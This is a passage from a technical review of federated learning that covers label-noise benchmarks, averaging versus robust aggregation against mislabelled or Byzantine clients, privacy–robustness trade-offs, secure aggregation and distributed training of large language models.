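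Jiang and colleagues concluded that no method was best in every setting. FedELC came first in nine of the 12 CIFAR-10 settings with artificial errors, but in only two of the 12 on CIFAR-100, where Co-teaching won six. RFL, which compares each client's average features for a class with those of other clients, had the highest accuracy on Clothing1M (71.8%) but only 5.2% on CIFAR-100 with random errors up to 40%. On news articles, symmetric cross-entropy, FedProx and RFA each won at least one setting, and RFA beat FedAvg in every setting, by 1.7 to 4.6 points.

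As in its original tests, FedELC clearly beat FedAvg on human labelling errors in CIFAR-10 only when the data were uneven. On evenly distributed data, FedAvg scored 88.4, the highest of all 18 methods. On the uneven data in the table, FedELC beat FedAvg by nine points, but FedProx achieved two thirds of that gain, scoring 79.2, without checking the labels for errors.

Training settings mattered at least as much as the choice of method. In one CIFAR-10 test with a Dirichlet parameter of 1 and batches of 64 images, FedAvg scored 73.4 and FedELC 74.1. Halving the batch size, which doubles the number of local steps, raised FedAvg to 79.5 and FedELC to 77.9. This helped FedAvg more than any defence had at the original batch size and put it ahead of FedELC. The models were probably far from fully trained after 120 rounds. The team also took most settings from the original papers without tuning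 them, and its lead author had led the work on FedELC.

### Wrong labels flatten the features

Jiang and colleagues also studied why wrong labels do harm. A neural network first turns an image into a list of features, its representation, from which the last layer picks a class. In a good model, the features vary in many independent directions, which helps the last layer tell the classes apart. The team measured this variation on correctly labelled test images using the singular values of the features' covariance matrix, which show how much the features vary along each direction. When more training labels were wrong, these values fell and the features occupied fewer dimensions, which researchers call dimensional collapse.

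The *FNBench* result is compatible with FedCorr, which recognises noisy clients because their predictions fill more dimensions. FedCorr measures how predictions on a client's own mislabelled images scatter around each class, whereas *FNBench* measures how much the shared model's features vary across all the test images.

To remedy this, the team added a penalty to the clients' loss, equal to the average squared correlation between pairs of features. On CIFAR-10 with random label errors, the penalty raised FedAvg's score by 2.3 points, Co-teaching's by 4.9 and Krum's by 9.5, but did not change FedELC's. The penalty came from earlier work on uneven data, and the team did not report its effect with correct labels, so the gain may have little to do with label errors.

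The benchmark also casts doubt on the assumption behind many label-correction methods that a model learns the correct labels before it memorises the wrong ones. Test accuracy did rise early and then decline when all clients had evenly distributed data and the same error rate. When error rates differed between clients, this early peak did not appear, so methods that need to act before memorisation starts have no clear point at which to act.

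### Newer tests rank the methods differently

In *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods share a weakness because they judge a label with a model that has trained on it. If the model has memorised a wrong label, it will predict that same label and the error will go undetected. They propose their own method, FedSO.

1. Each client splits its data into two halves. The server trains two models with FedAvg, one on the first halves and one on the second.
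2. Each model scores the labels it has not trained on.
3. Each client estimates how common each class is in its data and how often it mistakes one class for another. It uses these habits to turn the score into a probability that the label is correct.
4. A final model trains on all the original labels, weighted by these probabilities.

In step 3, if $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and $p$ is the probability that the label is correct, then

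$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \lambda\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the client's habits. Suppose there are 100 equally common classes, 40% of the labels are wrong, and the model gives the recorded label only a 5% chance. If the client's mistakes are spread evenly over all the other classes, any particular mistake is rare. Then $\lambda$ is about 148, and the label is 89% likely to be correct. If the client always confuses the class the model prefers with the recorded one, $\lambda$ is 1.5 and the probability is 7%.

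The tests had 20 clients, all of which took part in every round, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Every client had 40% wrong labels in the artificial case. Some clients always confused the same classes, while others made mistakes of every kind. These are the accuracies:

| Method | CIFAR-10, artificial errors | CIFAR-100, artificial errors | CIFAR-10, human errors | CIFAR-100, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
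| FedAvg | 72.8% | 40.7% | 69.1% | 50.9% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 81.8% | 54.6% | 79.5% | 54.0% |
| Co-teaching | 75.6% | 48.6% | 75.3% | 54.8% |
| FedCorr | 76.0% | 51.8% | 72.8% | 54.7% |
| FedNoRo | 66.9% | 42.5% | 65.5% | 51.5% |
| FedELC | 76.5% | 39.5% | 70.2% | 48.8% |
| FedSO | 87.8% | 68.0% | 83.5% | 61.4% |

FedELC's nine-point lead over FedAvg on human errors in CIFAR-10 shrank to one point here. Symmetric cross-entropy beat FedAvg by ten points on the same task, but trailed it by more than 12 in *FNBench*. Neither paper explains the difference, but they differed in the number of clients, client participation and length of training. Their results were closer on artificial errors. When 40% of labels were wrong on average, symmetric cross-entropy gained about nine points on CIFAR-10 in both papers.

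FedSO's large lead has several sources. One is that its models start from a network pretrained on the clients' images without labels, while the competing methods used their original starting points. On CIFAR-100 with artificial label errors, FedSO leads FedAvg by 27 points. Symmetric cross-entropy accounts for about 14 of these, pretraining for about eight, and the label weights for between five and six. On CIFAR-10, the label weights again added between five and six points, but pretraining added almost nothing.

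The paper's other experiments support weighting labels rather than changing them. Replacing suspicious labels with the most likely class lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on CIFAR-100, because it requires knowing the correct label as well as doubting the recorded one. When a model scored labels it had trained on, the same calculation accepted 97% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-100, compared with 8% for FedSO. The comparison included no robust aggregation rule, and every client took part in every round, so the setup resembles a group of hospitals more than a phone network.

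Real medical labels leave less room for improvement. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, June 2026) tested four specialised methods on six collections of medical images, divided among three to five clients. The task was segmentation, or outlining a structure such as a tumour. The models trained on outlines by single raters or software, and the paper compared their outlines with expert or consensus ones using the Dice score, where 100 is a perfect overlap.

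FedAvg scored 1.5 to 7.1 points lower when every client had noisy outlines than when the outlines were clean. The best specialised method for each dataset beat FedAvg by 0.2 to 6.2 points. FedSelect, which picks informative examples and clients, ranked first overall, followed by IOP-FL, which adapts the model to each client, then FedAvg and FedCorr. FedCorr was the best method on prostate tissue, where the labels were worst, but trailed FedAvg by almost 12 points on photographs of the retina. FedSelect also beat FedAvg on some datasets when all labels were clean, so not all of its advantage comes from handling label errors.

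Heavy mislabelling still greatly reduces the accuracy of plain averaging (FedAvg). In *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise* (2025), FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70% to 42% as label errors increased, although only the paper's own method lost less accuracy.

### Why averaging can beat a robust rule

Peng and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced the bounded-disturbance model, also proved when averaging is the better choice. In that model, a mislabelled client's gradient differs from the honest average $\nabla F$ by at most $A$. The paper measures heterogeneity by the honest client that differs most:

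$$\|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F(w)\| \le \xi \quad \text{for every honest client } i$$

A robust rule has quality $\rho$ if the distance from its result to the honest average is always at most $\rho$ times the largest distance from any honest update to that average. A smaller $\rho$ is better.

The main result is easy to derive if clients send exact gradients. Let $\tilde g$ be the average gradient of the mislabelled clients. With plain averaging, the model stops moving when

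$$(1-\delta)\,\nabla F(\hat w) + \delta\,\tilde g = 0$$

which is the same as $\nabla F(\hat w) = -\delta\,(\tilde g - \nabla F(\hat w))$. The difference in brackets is at most $A$ long, so the squared gradient is at most $\delta^2A^2$. With a robust rule, the model stops when the rule returns zero. At that point the honest average is at most $\rho\xi$ away from zero, so the squared gradient is at most $\rho^2\xi^2$. Peng and colleagues proved bounds of the same order for stochastic gradients with client momentum, plus terms that fade as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

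The averaging bound does not depend on heterogeneity, while the robust one grows with it. If $A = \xi$, the remaining errors are of the following order, in units of $\xi^2$. FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average.

| Rule | Order of the error | 10% mislabelled | 30% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | $\delta^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
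| FABA | $\delta^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

When 10% of clients have wrong labels, averaging and the trimmed mean have similar errors. At 30%, the trimmed mean's error is six times that of averaging, and a better robust rule would not help much, because no rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ in this range. Peng and colleagues also proved that any algorithm that ignores clients' identities leaves an error of at least $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)/8$ on some problem. When $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, the error of averaging is therefore within a constant factor of the lowest that such an algorithm can guarantee.

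These orders leave out constants, some of which are large. For a big model with ten clients, one of them bad, the proven bound on the trimmed mean's error is about 80 times the figure in the table. A rule may also do better in practice than its guarantee.

### When an honest client looks as extreme as a mislabelled one

Whether $A$ and $\xi$ are similar depends on the data. Suppose each client holds images of a single digit. A client with correctly labelled threes pushes the model to predict "three" for every image, while a client that has labelled all its eights as ones pushes it to predict "one". The two pushes are about equally strong, so the correctly labelled client is about as far from the average as the mislabelled one.

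Let $a$ be the length of the longest average input on any client, and assume that honest and mislabelled clients have inputs of similar size. For softmax regression with ten classes, the proof shows that neither $A$ nor $\xi$ can exceed $6.3a$. If the model starts from zero, it gives every class a probability of 10%, and with nine honest clients $\xi$ is then at least $0.8a$. These bounds allow $A$ to be almost eight times $\xi$, but the two were close in training.

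If all clients have similar data, honest gradients are nearly equal and $\xi$ is small. Wrong labels still produce a large $A$, so a robust rule has the better bound.

In the experiments, one client in ten either replaced each label $b$ with $9-b$ or used the class to which the current model gave the lowest probability. When each client held only one digit, averaging did best, although every method did worse than training without wrong labels. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the mislabelled client holds all the examples of its digit, so excluding it leaves none to train on. With MNIST spread evenly across clients, averaging did clearly worse than the robust rules for softmax regression. For neural networks on evenly distributed data, most methods stayed close to the result without wrong labels.

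A further test varied how uneven the data was and the share of labels the bad client flipped. These are some of the accuracies of a small neural network on MNIST. LFighter, a defence against flipped labels, groups similar gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned.

| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped on the bad client | Averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
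|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 94.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 93.7% | 92.3% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators*, averaging was within half a point of the best method at every level of unevenness, as long as the bad client flipped no more than 60% of its labels. A careless hospital is unlikely to get more than that wrong. When the client flipped all its labels, the result depended on how uneven the data was. With the unevenness parameter at 0.1, FABA and LFighter beat averaging by 11 points, despite the paper's title. At 0.01, averaging did better, and the robust rules lost between 3 and 15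 points even when every label was correct.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the group's earlier theory to networks without a server, in which each client combines its model with those of its neighbours. It proves that the error of averaging depends on the share of mislabelled clients in the whole network, while the error of a robust rule depends on the largest share in any honest client's neighbourhood. In one of the paper's networks, one client in ten was mislabelled but made up a third of some neighbourhoods. With very uneven data, the error in that network is of order $0.01\,\xi^2$ for averaging and $0.11\,\xi^2$ for the best robust rules. Robust rules can also fail if honest clients are connected only through a mislabelled one, since ignoring that client splits the network. With evenly distributed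 data, some robust rules still did better than averaging.

### One client that can send anything

The result fails if even one client can send arbitrary values, because $A$ and the error of plain averaging then have no upper limit.

Deliberate mislabelling can also be much worse than careless mislabelling, because an attacker can choose the most harmful labels. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies how close such an attacker can come to doing as much damage as one who sends false gradients. The bound $\delta^2A^2$ also covers these label attacks, but they may bring the actual error close to it.

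Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found that the distinction between bad data and Byzantine clients also matters for robust rules. Earlier work had shown that the two do about equal harm to how well a model fits the honest clients' training data. Boudou and colleagues instead studied performance on new data by measuring stability, which is how much the trained model can change when one honest training example changes. An unstable model may do well on its training data but badly on new data.

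One study examined, for convex losses, a rule that averages the $n-f$ updates that agree best, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are bad. Clients with bad data add instability of the order $f/(n-f)$, while Byzantine clients add at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ if they make up a third or more of all clients. With 15 clients, these expressions equal 0.5 and 1 when five are bad, and 0.9 and 2.6 when seven are bad. The gap arises because a client with bad data has to commit to a dataset before training, whereas a Byzantine client can watch the honest updates and react to them. When fewer than a third of the clients were bad, Byzantine clients still did more harm in a simulation, but it is unknown whether the gap there is more than a constant factor.

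An operator can gain some robustness by forcing clients to follow the protocol, even without checking their data. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a client prove, without revealing its data, that its update came from the dataset it committed to. Google's new system has a similar effect, because the server computes the gradients itself.

Norm-bounding is simpler. The server clips every update to a length of at most $C$. If honest updates are already within that length, a fraction $\delta$ of bad clients can shift the average by at most $2\delta C$, whatever they send. This restores a limit like $A$ without discarding any client, although a fixed $C$ becomes too loose as updates shrink.

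## Can robustness be combined with privacy protection?

The standard method for differential privacy also clips updates, but it then adds random noise, which makes bad updates harder to recognise. Secure aggregation conflicts with robust aggregation rules more directly, because it hides the individual updates that those rules compare.

### Privacy noise as a perturbation

A training method $M$ is differentially private if changing one protected unit of data hardly changes its output. The unit may be a single record or everything a client holds. For any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit, and any set $S$ of outputs,

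$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + p$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget and $p$ is a tiny failure probability. If we ignore $p$, the two probabilities can differ by about 11% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and by a factor of 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

To protect whole clients, the recipe shortens each update to at most length $C$ and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every parameter. Clipping comes first because the noise has to hide the largest difference one client can make. Two clipped updates are at most $2C$ apart, so for a single round with $\varepsilon$ below 1 it is enough to use

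$$s = \frac{2C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/p)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With $C = 1$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, this gives at least 10.6. Training for $T$ rounds on the same total budget raises $s$ roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$.

Even $s = 1$, which gives a much weaker guarantee, adds noise much larger than the updates of a large model. With a million parameters, each client's noise has a length of about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$, while the update has a length of at most 1. Averaging 10,000 clients divides the noise by 100, which still leaves a length of 10. Plain averaging can still work because the noise is spread over a million directions. Its component along the honest average has a length of only about 0.01 and changes sign from round to round.

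The full length of the noise affects rules that compare distances between updates. Any two honest updates are now about 1,414 apart, whatever the clients' data. If a bad client adds no noise and sends a vector of length 500 in a harmful direction, that vector is only about 1,118 away from each honest update. This is closer than the honest updates are to each other, so Krum selects it. The median does little better, because if 10% of clients are bad, they can shift it by about 0.14 in every parameter, a total shift of length 140.

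The server cannot rely on norm-bounding either. With noise added, honest messages have length 1,000, so the server has to accept that length from every client, and 1% of clients can then move the average by 10. Without the noise, the server could clip updates to length 1, and the same clients could move the average by at most 0.02.

A trusted server can add the noise once, to the sum of the clipped updates. With 10,000 clients, the average then has noise of length 0.1, compared with 10 when every client adds its own noise. In general, noise added by each of $n$ clients has $n$ times the power in the average, because the sum contains $n$ independent noise terms instead of one.

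*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows how the conflict between privacy and robustness affects batch sizes when every client adds its own noise. The privacy guarantee covers single examples, so larger batches require less noise because each example has less influence on the update. For a fixed share of bad clients, Krum and the median meet the standard robustness condition only if the batch size grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{nd}$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $d$ is the number of model parameters. For minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which assumes $f$ bad clients and averages the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together, the batch size must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt d$. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, MDA therefore requires more than 5,000 images per client at each step.

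When 11 clients, of which five could be bad, trained a 69-parameter model to recognise phishing, a batch size of 50 was enough for either privacy or robustness, but having both took 500. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) found the same pattern on pictures of clothing, where the batch size and the choice of aggregation rule hardly mattered until both protections were in use.

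The condition behind these batch sizes is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so a better rule might work with smaller batches. The privacy guarantee also covered only single steps and did not establish the total privacy loss over a full training run.

### The trade-off between privacy, robustness and accuracy

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, answered both questions for one setting. Each of $n$ clients holds $m$ records, and fewer than half the clients are Byzantine. The server follows the protocol but is curious, so every honest client has to protect each record before sending anything. The honest clients' gradients differ by at most $\zeta^2$ on average, as before. Any algorithm that meets these demands leaves a loss above the minimum of at least the order of

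$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2} + \frac fn\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m^2} + \frac fn\,\zeta^2$$

ignoring logarithms. The first term is the price of privacy alone and the last the price of robustness alone. The middle term is the extra price of having both. More records per client shrink the two privacy terms quickly but do nothing for the last one.

The proof of this lower bound needs a very small privacy budget $\varepsilon$. For ten hospitals with 10,000 records each, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.02. According to the paper, a slightly weaker bound holds without this condition.

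A matching algorithm exists for smooth, strongly convex losses with bounded gradients. Clients clip the gradient of each example, average the results, add noise and send momentum. For every possible group of $n-f$ clients, the server computes the variance of the updates in the direction where they vary most. It then averages the updates from the group with the smallest such variance. Measuring variance in one direction matters because the noise is spread over all directions. In the example with a million parameters and 10,000 clients, the total variance is about a million, but the largest variance in any one direction is about 120.

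With this rule, the extra error is small. The middle term is $f/d$ times the first, so with a million parameters and ten bad clients it is 100,000 times smaller. For the medians, the proven bound on the middle term is larger by a factor of $d$, which makes it ten times the error from privacy alone in this example.

However, the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of clients. There are 53,130 ways to leave out five of 25 clients and about 17 trillion ways to leave out ten of 100. The theorem shows that the conflict is less severe than the 2021 results suggested, but its rule is therefore usable only in small federations.

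### Noise that cancels in the sum

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) made the approach practical and reduced the noise. In its algorithm, CAFCOR, every pair of clients shares a secret random seed. Both clients generate the same noise from the seed, and one adds it to its message while the other subtracts it. This noise hides each message but cancels in the sum. A little independent noise remains to protect the sum.

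The noise does not fully cancel when some clients misbehave, because they may not add their half of it. The same happens when a client drops out.

To find bad updates, the server repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and lowers the weight of those far from the average in that direction. It keeps the weighted average from the step where this maximum variance was smallest. The computing time grows roughly in proportion to $f$, $n$ and $d$ instead of exponentially.

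The table compares the order of the error that privacy noise causes when the unit of privacy is a whole client and the model has more parameters than there are clients. The last row comes from a November 2026 result described below.

| Who adds the noise | Order of the error | 100 clients, 5 bad, in units of $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone, with no bad clients | $\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}$ | 100 |
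| Clients in pairs (CAFCOR) | $\frac{(f+1)\,d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$ | 6 |
| Trusted server, after a trimmed mean | $\left(1+\frac fn\right)\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$ | 1.05 |

In a test with 100 clients, five of them malicious, CAFCOR reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing. Plain averaging with a trusted server and no attackers did equally well. When each client added independent noise, the accuracy of plain averaging stayed around 30% or lower. When the malicious clients passed their random seeds to the server, CAFCOR needed more noise, and its accuracy on the digits fell by eight percentage points.

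The privacy in this test was weak, however. The privacy budgets ranged from 26 to 40, and at $\varepsilon = 26.4$ the two probabilities in the definition can differ by a factor of about 300 billion. Training also lasted only 30 rounds, on evenly distributed data.

### When clipping serves both aims

If the server sees the clipped updates before anyone adds noise, the clipping limit $C$ restricts how far bad clients can move the average, as under norm-bounding, and keeps the required noise proportional to $C/n$. Lowering $C$ reduces both the influence of bad clients and the noise, but it also shrinks unusually large updates from honest clients. With a limit of 5, for example, the average of the five hospitals that send 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 falls from 4 to 2.

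A robust rule changes how much noise is needed, because the noise must hide the largest change one client can make to the rule's result. For the trimmed mean, that change is at most $2C/(n-2f)$, compared with $2C/n$ for the average. With $n = 1{,}000$ clients, $f = 250$ of them bad, the limit for the trimmed mean is twice as large. For the median, adding clients does not reduce the noise needed, because one client can still decide the result when the others are evenly split.

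*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) proved that combining clipping with the trimmed mean is close to optimal when clients trust the server. For strongly convex losses, robustness multiplies the error from privacy noise by $1 + f/n$, which is less than 1.5, and adds the usual term of order $(f/n)\,\zeta^2$. The paper's lower bound matches this error up to constants and the ratio of the loss's largest to smallest curvature.

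In CAFCOR, the same trimmed mean has a bound $n$ times worse than that of the variance-based rule. This is because CAFCOR's clients add noise before the server trims their messages, whereas a trusted server trims clean updates and then adds noise to the result.

Xiang and colleagues' algorithm, ByzULDP, also uses momentum on the server, which averages the noisy results over several rounds. They tested it on images of digits and clothing with 1,000 clients, a quarter of them bad, each holding two classes of images. With privacy noise, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping reached useful accuracy, and the trimmed mean did best. With the trimmed mean, ByzULDP also beat CAFCOR, which solves a harder problem because it does not assume a trusted server. The theory covers less than the experiment because it requires the heterogeneity constant $B^2$ to stay below $1/(600\kappa)$, or about 0.0004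 with the trimmed mean's proven coefficient.

These proofs assume that gradients never exceed $C$, so that clipping changes nothing. That assumption fails even for a simple quadratic loss, whose gradient grows without limit. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) removes it. Each client keeps a running estimate of its own gradient and sends only the clipped difference between its latest momentum and that estimate. Anything clipped in one round remains in the difference and is sent later, so clipping only delays an unusual client's contribution.

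Their bound for clients that add their own noise contains the sum

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n-f}} + \sqrt{\kappa}\,\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\kappa}$$

The middle term is the product of the privacy noise and the rule's error. It exceeds the first term when $\kappa(n-f)$ is above 1, which for a good rule happens with more than about one bad client. In tests on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients, the method matched or beat two alternatives at privacy budgets from 3 to 23.

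### Robustness when the server sees only a sum

In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so each upload looks random but the masks cancel in the sum. According to *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), the server can learn that somebody in the group typed a certain word, but not who. Because the masks leave no noise in the sum, operators often add differential privacy.

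As with over-the-air aggregation, a server that receives only the sum cannot identify which client sent 1,000. In principle, the clients could compute a median under encryption. But in *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) consider the amount of computation prohibitive, since sorting and comparing encrypted numbers takes far more work than adding them.

RoFL has each client prove that its update is within a size limit. The client sends a commitment, which fixes the update without revealing it, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed update is within the limit. The commitments can be added up like the updates, so the server can check that the sum it receives matches what the clients committed to.

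For a model with 262,000 parameters, proving that an update's length was within a limit raised each client's upload to 75 MB, 72 times the size of the update alone. Proving a limit on the largest single parameter raised it to 51 MB, or 48 times the size. At the upload speed of the Raspberry Pi 5G network, 75 MB would take 26 seconds, while the update alone would take less than half a second. Proofs of other facts can add less overhead. *AnoFel* (2023) uses proofs to let clients take part anonymously. They made up 39% of the running time on handwritten digits but only 7% on a larger image task, where training took longer.

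Limiting the length of client updates stops the crudest attacks. In one of Lycklama and colleagues' tests, one malicious client among the 30 in a round multiplied its update by 30 and taught the model to read sevens as ones. A limit of 4 prevented this. When an attacker took part in every round, the misreading rate stayed above 95% without a limit, and a limit of 1 stopped the attack with hardly any loss of accuracy on other digits. Limits did much less when the target was rare, such as sevens written in the European style, because few honest clients have such examples and so their updates do little to counteract the attacker's.

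Another option is to reveal more than one sum. The server divides the clients into groups, runs secure aggregation within each, and applies a robust rule to the group averages, much as ROTAF does over the air. With 10,000 clients in 100 groups, the median can withstand up to 49 corrupted groups, so it tolerates any 49 bad clients. Grouping weakens privacy or requires more noise, because each sum covers 100 clients instead of 10,000 and needs enough noise to protect them. In the million-parameter example, the noise in the overall average would have a length of about 1, compared with 0.1 for a single sum and 10 for separate updates.

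Trusted hardware avoids this compromise, because a sealed program can inspect individual updates and release only the combined result. Google's newer system already computes gradients this way. The slowdown depends on how much of the work runs inside the sealed processor. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown for a single company that must prove it added the privacy noise it promised. Training language models entirely inside a sealed processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training on graphics chips. When the graphics chips computed the gradients and the sealed processor added the noise and rechecked randomly chosen steps, the overhead was 4.4% to 14.9%.

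Spot checks can miss occasional cheating. In the attacks Ge and colleagues tried, tampering with fewer than 50 steps brought little or no benefit, but they do not claim this holds for every attack. They also did not include a robust rule in their measurements. A median over the updates should need far less computing than training, though 10,000 updates with a million parameters each take up 40 GB.

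### Can the radio channel supply the noise?

With over-the-air aggregation, the channel adds up the updates, and receiver noise perturbs the sum without having to be added deliberately. Several papers have therefore proposed using this noise to protect privacy, including *Privacy For Free* (2020) and *Differentially Private AirComp Federated Learning with Power Adaptation Harnessing Receiver Noise* (2020).

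The accounting is simple if clients clip their updates and invert their channels correctly. The server receives $\gamma\sum_i\Delta_i + z$, where $z$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ per parameter. Dividing by $\gamma$ gives the sum with noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\gamma$, which must be at least the required $s$. Over many rounds, the privacy loss accumulates in proportion to

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \frac{\gamma_t^2C^2}{\sigma^2}$$

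and $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as the square root of this total.

Channel noise provides enough privacy by itself only if the signal is weak enough relative to it. Suppose the privacy target requires $s = 10$. If $\sigma/\gamma$ is 12 at full power, clients don't need to change anything. If it is 2, they must either cut $\gamma$ to a fifth, which reduces transmit power to 1/25, or add noise of their own. Because the powers of independent noises add, the artificial noise would need a standard deviation of 9.8 in the sum. *Providing Differential Privacy for Federated Learning Over Wireless* (2024) combines channel noise and artificial noise in this way.

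Concentrating noise in the early rounds can reduce its harm to training. *Privacy For Free* points out that early noise usually affects convergence less than later noise, while the privacy loss depends on the total noise. Clients can therefore transmit at low power at first and at higher power towards the end, as in Wei and Shen's power schedule.

The weak point is that nobody guarantees the value of $\sigma$. The 2020 paper on receiver noise calls it "often uncontrollable" and adjusts the transmit power instead, but this works only if clients know how low the noise can fall. Interference doesn't help much, because it may disappear in the next round and may not be Gaussian.

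Worse, the server owns the receiver, and clients may want protection from the server itself. If it combines 100 antennas with independent noise, it can cut the noise power 100-fold and raise $\varepsilon$ about tenfold. *Differentially Private Over-the-Air Federated Learning Over MIMO Fading Channels* (Liu, Yan and Zhang, 2023) and *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) include multiple antennas in their analysis, but clients must still trust the server to use the equipment it declares. An eavesdropper next to a phone may also receive its signal far more clearly than the server does.

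Cutting transmit power for the sake of privacy also adds to the power advantage that an attacker already has over honest clients.

Clients can add all the required noise themselves, so that privacy does not depend on the channel and any receiver noise is extra protection. Each adds noise with power $s^2/(n-f)$ per parameter, which keeps the sum protected even if $f$ clients add none.

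## Do the findings carry over to large models trained on unreliable machines?

Most experiments so far have used small image classifiers. Language models have billions of parameters, and several projects now train them on machines in different places, connected by the ordinary internet. Each machine or cluster acts as a client. Projects usually do this because no single site has enough chips, not to protect privacy. The training text is mostly public, so the operator can give each client a random share of it, which removes most data heterogeneity.

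### DiLoCo and dropped communication

Ordinary training combines the gradients from all chips after every step, which is too slow over the internet. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted FedAvg to language models. Each client takes $E = 500$ local steps with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The server then applies Nesterov momentum to the average update $\bar\Delta_t$:

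$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + \bar\Delta_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.7\,(\bar\Delta_t + 0.9\,m_t)$$

Plain averaging did poorly in the tests. Momentum also prolongs the effect of errors. Unless later updates correct it, an error $e$ in one round's average eventually moves the model by $7e$, compared with $e$ under FedAvg. However, momentum amplifies the correct part of the update by the same factor.

With eight clients, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data, and communicated 500 times less. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

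To simulate failed connections, the researchers dropped each client's update with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. A client that failed to connect kept its own model and continued training, much as in FedPBC, so its work was delayed rather than lost. Perplexity spiked temporarily, but even with half of the updates missing and a different kind of text on each client, its final value was only 2.1% higher than with no dropped updates. Uneven data alone did no lasting harm. The researchers also changed the number of clients during training, for example from four to eight or the reverse. The result depended on the total amount of computing and hardly on when it was available.

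These tests cover only the mildest kind of missing update, because every client was equally likely to drop out and so no kind of text was systematically missing. The models had at most 400 million parameters, and *DiLoCo* assumed that all clients work at the same speed. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), a replication, found that training with eight clients was slower at first to improve the model than ordinary training.

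Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets the server update the model without waiting for every client. The server divides the model into fragments and updates them one at a time. For each fragment, it waits for a minimum number of clients, adds a short grace period if there is time to spare, and merges the updates that have arrived. Clients keep training in the meantime.

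The paper simulated a system of 2.4 million chips in which each chip fails once a year on average, so one fails every 13 seconds. When all the chips worked as a single client and the system could continue without the broken ones, it used 40% of its capacity for useful work. Dividing the chips among 16 clients raised this to 86%. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

The merging rule could bias training if clients' data differed. A client's weight is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it has processed, multiplied by its tokens per step. At equal batch sizes, a client that works half as fast as another gets half the weight. Its update is also about half as large, so it has roughly a quarter of the faster client's influence. If the slower client in the earlier two-client example had the loss $(x-10)^2$, training would settle near 2 instead of 5. This is harmless when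 every client has a random share of the same text, but it would matter for hospitals, whose data differ.

### Scoring strangers' contributions

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, in an early large run over the internet. The company used DiLoCo on up to 14 machines, each with eight graphics chips, and approved the participants in advance. Its later project, *INTELLECT-2*, opened reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-parameter model to anyone with suitable hardware.

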